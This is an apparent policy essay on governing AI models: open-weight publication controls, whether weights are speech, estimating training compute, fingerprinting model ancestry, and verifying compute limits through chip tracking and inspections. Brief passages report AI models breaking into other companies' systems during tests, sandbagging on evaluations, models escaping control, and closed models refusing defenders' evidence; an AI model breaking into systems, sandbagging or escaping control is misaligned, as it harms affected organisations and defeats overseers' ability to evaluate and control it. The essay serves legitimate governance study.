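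Open models are now close behind closed ones. In June 2026 the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3 scored 57 when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, about three points below the strongest closed model. American companies have since released better models, and the best open models were still some months behind in early December. Index points are a rough guide, since two models with similar totals can differ greatly on a dangerous skill such as finding software vulnerabilities.

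### The dispute over controlling publication

The argument for control is that publishing a model's weights is permanent, while a provider can still filter or withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous. This gives governments a reason to test a very capable model before its weights are published, even if they would not intervene with a hosted model until something went wrong.

Opponents reply that governments should look at marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. A 2023 brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford argued that the evidence of added danger was limited. That was a fair conclusion about the much weaker models of the time. The same test could justify restricting an open model today if it were the first to give the public some harmful ability, though the tenth model with that ability would add much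 less danger.

Industry has mostly opposed restrictions. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter urging the US government to avoid premature limits on open models, and the number of signatories soon rose to 77. They argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one provider. Many of them have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run these models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open weights but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

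Researchers and defenders also benefit from having a model's weights. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack. Leading closed American models had refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

A licence for open weights would be difficult to design. Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access and do little about foreign risks. A single user who passed the check could also repost the file.

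Foreign supply is probably the biggest obstacle to controlling publication. The United States can stop an American company from publishing weights, but K3 and GLM-5.2 would still be available. A restriction might also send customers to Chinese companies, which *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes as giving away weights to sell related products. At today's level of capability, a control on publication would therefore need China's agreement to have much effect. It could be more effective for a model well ahead of anything available abroad.

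Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt their developers from duties to reduce risk. A rule could require developers to test a model and fix serious problems before deciding whether to publish it, and the same rule would apply to closed models.

### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the things a user needs that the downloaded file does not supply.

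Chips are the clearest example, since a developer that wants to go beyond K3 still needs thousands of them. Just Security finds that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, but doubts that they can still determine which country leads in AI. Amodei likewise put tighter chip controls first among his alternatives to a ban.

Hosting companies are another possible point of control. Just holding K3's weights in memory takes about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people will rent access to such a model rather than run it, and the host can filter requests and suspend accounts. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), companies that provide access are often the best placed to act. This would help against ordinary criminals who rent access, but a government or a well-funded group can buy 20 chips and run the model itself, and smaller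 open models need far fewer chips.

### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts last considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a controlled export.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or the paper that described it. He sued, and a district court held that both were speech, as Lawfare recounts. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it required official permission before speaking. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could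 not challenge a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A rule aimed at what a program does can survive if it serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

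Both decisions concerned source code, which people write and read. Nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion weights, so weights look more like object code or a machine. Researchers do study weights and publish them for colleagues, but studying something doesn't make it speech, just as a chemical sample doesn't become speech when a chemist studies it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* discusses this theory in connection with SB 1047, a California safety bill. Its authors disagreed about the bill's merits but agreed that the constitutional objection was quite weak. Lawfare has also published an article arguing the opposite, that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to the strongest protection, though it concedes that this is contestable.

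Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections either way. The Bernstein ruling suggests that these protections might be narrow published criteria, a short deadline for officials and prompt judicial review.

The existing export system would need changes to meet that standard. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual court review of agency action, and the June letter to Anthropic had no end date. Adding open weights to the control list without new procedures would expose the rule to the same challenge that Bernstein brought. The protections would also create a practical problem, because a judge might have to rule on a model's dangers within weeks, using evidence the government wants to keep secret.

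### What guarding the file still achieves

Distillation makes closed weights less valuable to a thief, since a competitor can get some of the model's capabilities by querying it. But the distiller has to keep its access, pay for the answers and train its own model, while a thief gets the whole model at once. The thief also gets capabilities that customers never see, because a filter that blocks answers about hacking also keeps them out of a distiller's training data. Nobody outside the company can distil a model that the company uses only internally, so security matters more for unreleased models than for those already on sale.

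Publishing open models' weights does more to reduce the value of guarding a closed model's weights, but only once an open model catches up. If open models are six months behind, output checks that stretch a theft to 200 days, as in the example from Rinberg and colleagues, would leave the thief with a model no better than one he could by then download for free.

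## What does a finished model reveal about how it was trained?

An inspector who gets a full copy of the weights of a model found running abroad can count its parameters in a few minutes. The weights are also good evidence of whether the model was derived from someone else's, which an investigator who suspects theft needs to know. But they are poor evidence of how many operations the training took, which ECCN 4E091 depended on and China's draft partly depends on.

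### Estimating training compute

Analysts usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

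Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

With 17 trillion tokens the total is 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the 10^26 threshold. The two files are still the same size.

Real models differ by much more than this. *UberWeb* (2026) lists estimates for a dozen small models, including two with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, a fifteenfold difference in compute. Qwen3-1.7B took more than twice as much compute as Llama-3.2-3B, a model nearly twice its size, because Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

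Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of weights ("experts") but use only a few of them for each token. For these models, N counts only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters. If a trillion-parameter model has 50 billion active parameters, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes only 4.5 × 10^24 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take about 330 trillion tokens, roughly nine times the largest figure in the *UberWeb* list. Even without knowing D, an inspector can therefore sometimes be fairly confident that a model's initial training stayed below that threshold. The weights show how many experts a model has, but the number used for each token is normally in a separate settings file.

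The rule itself is too rough for models closer to the line, because it leaves out the computation that relates each token to the rest of the text. This computation is small for short texts and grows with length. By the estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the rule can ignore it for a model that represents each token with 10,000 numbers only if the texts are well under 120,000 tokens. The two runs in the example differ by just 13 per cent, so this error could put a model on the wrong side of the line.

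Reinforcement learning makes the estimate harder. In this later stage, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training favours the better ones. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts six operations per parameter for each token in training, plus two per parameter for each token the model writes. If a separate teacher model scores the training text, that adds two operations per teacher parameter for each token.

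Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10^25 model has it generate 1.5 trillion tokens of answers and then trains it on all of them. The training adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Generating the answers takes another 3 × 10^24, which would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The model therefore exceeds the threshold only if the rule counts the operations used to generate the answers, and an inspector cannot tell from the weights how many answers the model generated.

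The model file also doesn't record abandoned training runs. A developer that trains three versions of a model and keeps the best has done three times the computation that the formula gives. Regulators writing a rule to identify powerful models have little reason to count the two discarded versions, but anyone comparing the estimate with a company's total chip use would have to include them.

The formula can also greatly overestimate the computation done by the company that holds the model, if that company started from existing weights. In *Llama 3 Meets MoE* (2024), researchers converted Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 into a mixture of experts, a process called upcycling. The conversion took 11,000 hours of chip time, compared with an estimated 1.6 million to train the same design from scratch on all of Llama 3's data. ECCN 4E091 also counted the original developer's operations, so applying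 it correctly required knowing where a model came from.

There seems to be no established method for working out the number of training tokens, D, from the weights. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training open models, takes its figures from model descriptions, code repositories and papers. If the number of tokens is missing, it calculates it from the size of the dataset and the number of passes the developer made through it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reconstructs the number of passes from the text length, batch size and number of training steps. All these figures come from developers, who can publish false ones if they have something to hide.

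A model's performance is only weak evidence of a large run, because some developers use compute much more efficiently than others.

### How weights preserve a model's ancestry

Before training starts, a program fills the weights with random numbers. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of the original arrangement. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order depends on the random start. If someone fine-tunes the model, unit 7 in the new version still resembles unit 7 in the original. In a model with a different random start, the closest match to unit 7 could be anywhere in the layer, even if both developers used the same data.

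In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how closely the order of the units agrees between the two models. The result is a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models had independent random starts.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama, which gave 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 and then trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts. They found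 no sign of a relationship at any of four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens.

The test also helped identify the leaked Mistral model Miqu-70B, which shares its origin with Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple test by shuffling the units in each layer, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed another version that compares two groups of weights that have to be shuffled together. It still identified a related model after they replaced any one of 32 layers with a wider layer trained from scratch. But this version has no mathematical guarantee, and a determined adversary could try many other changes.

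Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested two other disguises. They first added random noise to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. When the noise was as large as the original values, two models scored near chance on a multiple-choice exam, but the test still identified them easily, so a thief using this method would ruin the model before hiding it. They then replaced a small model's embeddings and its whole vocabulary, and retrained it. The test found no significant match after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, but an overwhelming one by 3.3 billion.

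Zhang and Goldstein warn that some combinations of mathematical changes might still escape their method. The method also cannot show how related models descend from one another. If two companies accuse each other of copying, a match shows that their models share an origin, but the companies would need dated records to show whose came first.

### How often the tests are wrong

A comparison in *Spanner* (2026) used 60 related pairs of models and 90 unrelated ones. The related pairs included models that developers had fine-tuned, upcycled or pruned, which means removing parts to make a model smaller. With each method set to flag no more than 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the share of related pairs it found was:

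| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | Weights | 100% |
| Spanner | Weights | 96.7% |
| HuRef | Weights | 86.7% |
| Trace | Weights | 66.7% |
| PCS | Weights | 43% |
| REEF | The model's internal activity | 30% |

AWM's developers assembled these pairs, which may have favoured their method. The sample is also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. With 90 pairs, a single false alarm is a rate of more than 1 per cent, and a method with none could still have a true rate of about 3 per cent.

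An inspector with no particular parent in mind has to compare the suspect model with many candidates, which makes false matches more likely. With 1,000 candidates and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, there would be about ten. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by producing a short list of candidates, with a stated level of confidence that it includes every true relative. Tests with extremely small p-values also work well with long lists, as long as their assumptions hold.

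Some fingerprints fail after fairly ordinary changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that the PCS fingerprint lost almost all its signal after pruning. Other methods can reflect subject matter rather than ancestry. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), researchers trained related and unrelated models further on the same text and found that several existing methods largely tracked how similar that text was to the original training data. Their own fingerprint, which depends on the model's random initialization, still identified the true descendants.

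None of this detects distillation, because the student model starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count a model distilled from another's outputs as independent.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025 a weight fingerprint led to a public accusation against Huawei. The company had released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training a new model from scratch.

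Their method uses four large arrays of weights in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. For each array, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread. Plotting the standard deviations layer by layer gives four curves per model, and they compared the shapes of these curves between models. A correlation of 1 would mean the shapes matched exactly. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, while most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba turned one of its own small models into a mixture of experts, a known case of upcycling.

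The accusers also had evidence from Huawei's published code, which contained a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It added that Pangu Pro MoE was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

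The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. An anonymous author claiming to work on Pangu then posted that Huawei had built on other companies' models. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reported that Huawei declined to comment on the post and that the author did not answer questions from the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns.

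The copyright notice is weak evidence, since developers often reuse open-source code and Huawei's explanation accounts for it. The correlation is harder to dismiss, because Zhang and Goldstein found the same method 99.6 per cent accurate on a standard benchmark. However, the method reduces an array of millions of weights to a single number, so two developers who made similar design choices might get similar curves without sharing any weights. Yoon and colleagues compared only about a dozen models, and some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations as high as 0.9.

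*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) gives more reason for caution. It tested the method in a study of more than 110 model pairs. The method correctly gave high scores to models that shared a parent, but its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series. A fairly high score therefore does not reliably distinguish a common design from a coincidence. The paper proposed Trace as an improvement, but Trace then missed a third of the related pairs in the *Spanner* comparison.

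A test that matches individual units would provide better evidence against Huawei, because a separately trained model should not reproduce the accidental order of Qwen's units. Both companies have published their weights, so outsiders can run this test without Huawei's help. Even a clear match would not show how much training Huawei had added. Yoon and colleagues took their figure of 13 trillion tokens from Huawei's own documentation.

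### Tracing a model through its answers

An inspector who has only an ordinary account with the service running a suspect model can use the test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025). The inspector sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. Prompts with an obvious continuation are no use, because every model would give the same answer. The inspector then counts how often the suspect's first token matches that of each other model.

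Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 45 per cent of 3,000 prompts, and with the most similar control model on 30 per cent. A gap that large is almost certainly not due to chance, so the tester concludes that the suspect probably derives from the parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections with more than 600 models between them. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships the test reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the models that were derived from another. They got similar results with only 500 prompts by choosing more informative ones. Increasing the number of random prompts helped the test find more descendants but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up small similarities between unrelated models.

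The choice of control models matters a great deal. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55 per cent in one collection and to below 10 per cent in the other, which contained many specialised models. If the suspect model writes code and none of the controls do, any other coding model will look like its parent.

The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may be quite different for frontier models. Nikolić and colleagues also left out developers who deliberately alter a model's answers to avoid detection. The test is cheap enough to use as grounds for requesting the weights, but it is too error-prone to prove theft by itself.

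Two models can also be alike because their developers used the same data or the same teacher model. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models with a large catalogue of others. Qwen models made up 28.1 per cent of the closest neighbours of Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, and 20.4 per cent of the closest neighbours of those NVIDIA had built itself, compared with 14.9 per cent across the catalogue.

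Queries can also reveal a little about training data. A membership inference test tries to determine from a model's responses to a particular text whether that text was in the training set. It might show that a developer had used a certain restricted document, but it checks only one text at a time and does not show how much data the developer used in total.

### Proof-of-learning

If the developer cooperates, it can supply the history that the weights lack. In 2021 researchers proposed proof-of-learning, in which a developer keeps enough records for someone else to repeat parts of the training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes how it works:

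1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between one saved copy, or checkpoint, and the next.
2. The inspector chooses some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training on the recorded data.
3. The inspector compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. To allow for rounding, the inspector accepts any result within a set distance.

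For a very large model, this takes a lot of storage and computation. If each checkpoint takes 10 bytes per parameter, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model fill 10 petabytes. Repeating every interval would mean training the whole model again. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would occupy about 290 chips for 90 days, on the earlier assumptions about chip speed.

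An inspector who checks only a few intervals can miss falsified ones. If a developer has falsified one interval out of 1,000 and the inspector repeats ten at random, the chance of catching it is 1 per cent. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that developers may also refuse to take part, since the records would expose their weights and methods.

The allowance for rounding creates a more basic problem, because someone with stolen weights can invent a series of earlier checkpoints that lead up to them and adjust the data so that each repeated interval ends close enough to pass. The original proof-of-learning paper argued that faking a proof would take as much work as training the model, but did not prove it, and the 2021 attack was designed to succeed with less. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) objected that the known attacks either could not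 be reproduced or could be blocked if inspectors changed their settings. But it also found deeper weaknesses, and concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training works.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a broader goal, called proof-of-training-data. The developer has to convince an inspector that a particular set of data produced the weights. A successful proof could also establish how much compute the training took, because it would supply the missing D.

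They added two checks. The developer commits in advance to the seed that determines the random numbers in training, so it cannot later pick a starting point to fit a false training history. The inspector also tests each checkpoint on the data that the developer claims to have just used. Models briefly do better on text they have recently seen, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement, the developer probably did not use that text when it claimed to. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide range of attacks, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning at the time.

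It is harder to detect data that the developer used but left out of the record. A checkpoint can show the expected improvement on every declared text even if the developer secretly mixed in others. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method also does not work if the developer cannot know all the data before training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training data, so the method does not cover a large part of how developers now train their best models.

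Cryptography offers a much stronger guarantee because the developer can prove mathematically, without revealing the data, that it carried out every training step correctly. However, this method is slow. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, and a full training run needs many thousands of updates.

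Liu and Sharma's own system makes a short record of every update but repeats only a few of the updates. Each record contains fingerprints of the data, of the weights before and after the update, and of the other numbers that the training program carries forward. A separate program signs the records and links them in a chain, so that changing one breaks the chain. The system fingerprints the weights by multiplying them by a fixed set of numbers. An undeclared change either alters this fingerprint or has to alter a great many weights, and a change to that many weights is easier to catch when the inspector repeats an update.

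The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, the system increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. A 19 per cent increase would add 17 days to a 90-day run, which a company racing its competitors would notice but could probably tolerate. A trillion-parameter model is about 500 times larger than the largest tested, so the overhead at that scale is unknown.

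The security of this fast version depends on the program that signs the records, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. That may be reasonable for their main purpose, making published research easier to trust, but a government hiding a large training run could put far more effort into breaking the disguise. Liu and Sharma also describe a more secure way to run the program, using cryptographic proofs, but they chose the disguised version because it is faster.

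Recording each batch of data as it is used might suit reinforcement learning better than a method that needs the whole dataset in advance. To calculate the total compute, an inspector would probably still need a separate count of the answers the model generated, because the chain records only changes to the weights.

All these methods need records made during training. A developer that did not save its checkpoints or run the signing program cannot produce a trustworthy history afterwards, even if it wants to. A government that wants such proof for a future model has to impose a record-keeping requirement before training begins, and for existing models it must rely on whatever the developer kept.

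| Question | Access needed | How sure the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| How many parameters does the model have? | Weights | Practically certain |
| How many parameters does it use per token? | Weights and settings file | High, if the settings are genuine |
| How much compute did training take? | Developer's training records | As reliable as the records; weights alone give at best a rough limit |
| How much compute went into abandoned runs? | Developer's records of all its computing | The finished model gives no answer |
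| Does it derive from a particular model? | Both sets of weights | Very high after ordinary fine-tuning; lower after pruning or deliberate disguise |
| Does it derive from a particular model? | Queries to both models and to suitable controls | Moderate for small models; untested against evasion |
| Did the developer use a particular text? | Queries or weights | Uncertain |
| Did the developer use only the data it declared? | Records made during training | Promising up to 2 billion parameters, if the developer cannot tamper with the signing program |

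## Can monitoring the trained model replace monitoring its training?

A government that cannot read a model's training history from its weights has two options. It can use activity monitoring to watch the chips, data centres and runs that train models. Or it can drop rules about training, regulate only the finished model, and use artifact monitoring to check what the model is and where its weights are. If artifact monitoring were enough, inspectors could stay out of most data centres.

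### The case for watching only the model

A rule about the trained model can directly target the capability that worries the government, for example by banning the release of models that help people make nerve agents. A cap of 10^26 training operations instead limits something that only tends to accompany danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system built on monitoring chips but accepts that a limit on operations may fail to capture the goal of preventing harmful capabilities. A rule about the model also still works when training methods improve, and it applies equally to a model that a company trained from scratch, distilled from a competitor's or built on someone else's weights.

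Most of the danger also comes from the product. A criminal cannot use a run that failed, or a model that its developer deleted.

Inspecting the finished model is also less intrusive than monitoring its training. Someone who watches every run may see the code, data and methods, which developers guard closely, while a test of the finished model can return just a pass or fail. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from several organisations, none of which showed its data to the others. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

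The case for monitoring only the trained model is persuasive for many rules. An export licence for weights or a duty to test a model before release can work without anyone knowing how many operations were used to train the model. Relying on the trained model alone is harder when a developer has something to hide or when the rule is about the training itself.

### A declared model held where it should be

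If a developer has registered a model and keeps its weights in an approved data centre, an inspector can quickly compare the weight file's hash with the registered one and count the model's parameters. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes longer. The inspector can repeat these checks as often as the rules allow, and the meters and logs discussed earlier help show whether a copy has left the data centre.

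The inspector still has to confirm that the registered file is the one used to serve customers. The model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists sandbagging among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models. Monitoring the training would not solve either problem, and in this case it adds little beyond confirming the developer's account of how it made the model.

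### An undeclared model that nobody outside has seen

If the developer secretly trains a second model and uses it only internally, perhaps to find software vulnerabilities, the inspector has no file to open or service to query. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products miss private uses such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unsafe research.

Artifact monitoring might find a secretly trained model if somebody leaks it or sells access to it. The model might also leave indirect signs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including tests for unexplained capability gains. If a declared model improves by far more than its declared training can explain, the developer may have used a hidden model to train it. The developer may also have found a better algorithm, so the result would justify questions but not an accusation.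 In either case, monitoring can detect the secret model only after it exists, and may never detect it.

Monitoring training can work earlier than monitoring the trained model, because a large training run occupies many chips for months. An inspector who knows where those chips are can ask what they are running before the model exists.

### A declared model trained past its limit

Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, and a developer declares 9 × 10^25 but uses 1.2 × 10^26. As the previous section explained, the weights give at best a rough bound on the compute used. If the inspector recorded a hash of the weights when the developer said training had finished, a different hash later would show that training had continued, but not for how long.

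The difference is much easier to see at the data centre. On 30,000 chips, the declared run takes 87 days and the real one 116. A power meter would record an extra month at close to full load, and the developer would have to explain it while the run was still going.

Supporters of a product rule can reply that the extra month does not matter, because a model that passes its safety tests is acceptable and the government can stop the release of one that fails. This is a good reply when the compute limit is only a stand-in for capability. It is weaker when officials doubt that the tests find everything dangerous. It fails if two rival states have agreed on the limit to stop either from pulling ahead, because they have then promised each other to limit the number of operations itself.

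### A model whose training is the danger

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit large-scale training. Article VII provides for checks on how chips are used. If those checks cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method must confirm that they stay off.

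Supporters of such a treaty may believe that a very capable model could escape control or attack other systems before its developer has finished it. The break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 happened during tests, so a model can cause harm outside the laboratory without anyone deploying it for that purpose. But the break-ins involved nothing like the loss of control that the treaty is meant to prevent.

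Monitoring a trained model starts too late to replace monitoring its training, because there must first be a model to examine. An inspector could examine checkpoints during training, but would already need to be monitoring the data centre to know that a run had started and to get its checkpoints.

### How large is a forbidden run?

It takes 30,000 H100-class chips about 96 days to perform 10^26 operations, assuming, as earlier, that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

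Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, the run needs 30 MW and uses roughly 69 gigawatt-hours over its 96 days. The table pairs their descriptions of different facilities with the time each would need to complete the run alone.

| Chips | Power | What a satellite might show | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
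| 30,000 | 30 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | 96 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | The same equipment beside a fairly small building | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

A site small enough to look ordinary is therefore too small to finish a run of this size alone in any useful time. To hide such a run, a developer has to conceal a large site or split the work across many small ones.

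Baker and colleagues recommend tracking chips rather than the other things that training needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten trace two common ideas in this field to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. One is to track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and the other is to rerun parts of the work that a developer says its chips did. The 2025 and 2026 reports add much more detail on inspections, sensors and secrecy, but most still combine some version of both ideas.

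A register of new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Officials could record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was where its owner said.

Chips already in use are harder to register. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those would still be enough for 33 simultaneous runs of the kind in the table, although nobody has shown that they are in one place or held by anyone with something to hide. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish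 where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that hold only about 15 per cent of the chips.

Satellites can help detect large data centres. A building for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres but may have a row of tall cooling towers, which are rare on American commercial buildings of that size. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure depends on this analysis alone and that intelligence agencies may do better.

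Electricity records are another source of evidence, because a data centre's load stays nearly constant day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, so an unusual bill can help an inspector decide where to look but cannot show that a site is an AI data centre. The inspector also needs the local utility to hand over its records.

Somebody then has to inspect the site in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspection as something governments could deploy now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. Governments may also never use a right to inspect at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections at any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher writes that no member has yet done so.

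### Checking what the chips did

An inspector who has found 30,000 chips still needs to know whether they trained a model, answered customers' questions or sat idle. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses. The inspector first checks that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, then that it accounts for all the computing the chips could have done.

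Suppose the 30,000 chips could have performed 10^26 operations in 96 days. The developer declares 6 × 10^25 operations for customers, 3 × 10^25 for a permitted training run and the rest as idle time. The inspector reruns random samples of the declared work to confirm it is genuine, and reads the power meters to check whether the chips declared idle were running. If those chips were running at full load, the developer has left 10^25 operations undeclared.

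A developer could cheat by understating its software's efficiency. If it claims to use 30 per cent of the chips' rated speed but achieves 40, it finishes the declared work in three-quarters of the time and can use the remaining quarter for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved research problem. Even honest accounts have a margin of error. If the margin is 5 per cent, a developer could hide 5 × 10^24 operations in each 96-day period, which is too few to train a new model at the threshold but plenty for further training of an existing one.

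Network traffic gives separate evidence of training, because chips that train a model together normally exchange large amounts of data, while a model that is only answering questions can run on a small group of chips. Article VII of the draft treaty suggests limiting the bandwidth between chips to a level that allows permitted use but prevents large-scale training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the data centre's outside connection that hashes and timestamps everything entering and leaving. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches those records. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, which matters when one side made the chips.

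Mechanisms inside the chips could give the most precise records, but they also cause the most suspicion, because an outsider cannot examine every part of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think adding new functions to chips would take years. Separate devices on the network can use older, simpler components that both sides can inspect, and might be ready after several months of concentrated work. Overall, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

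Checks that rely on people may be quicker to set up than those that rely on hardware. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate checks, alongside those using chips, network devices and power sensors. Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret project's risk of exposure rises with every employee who knows about it, though a small, loyal team may still keep quiet.

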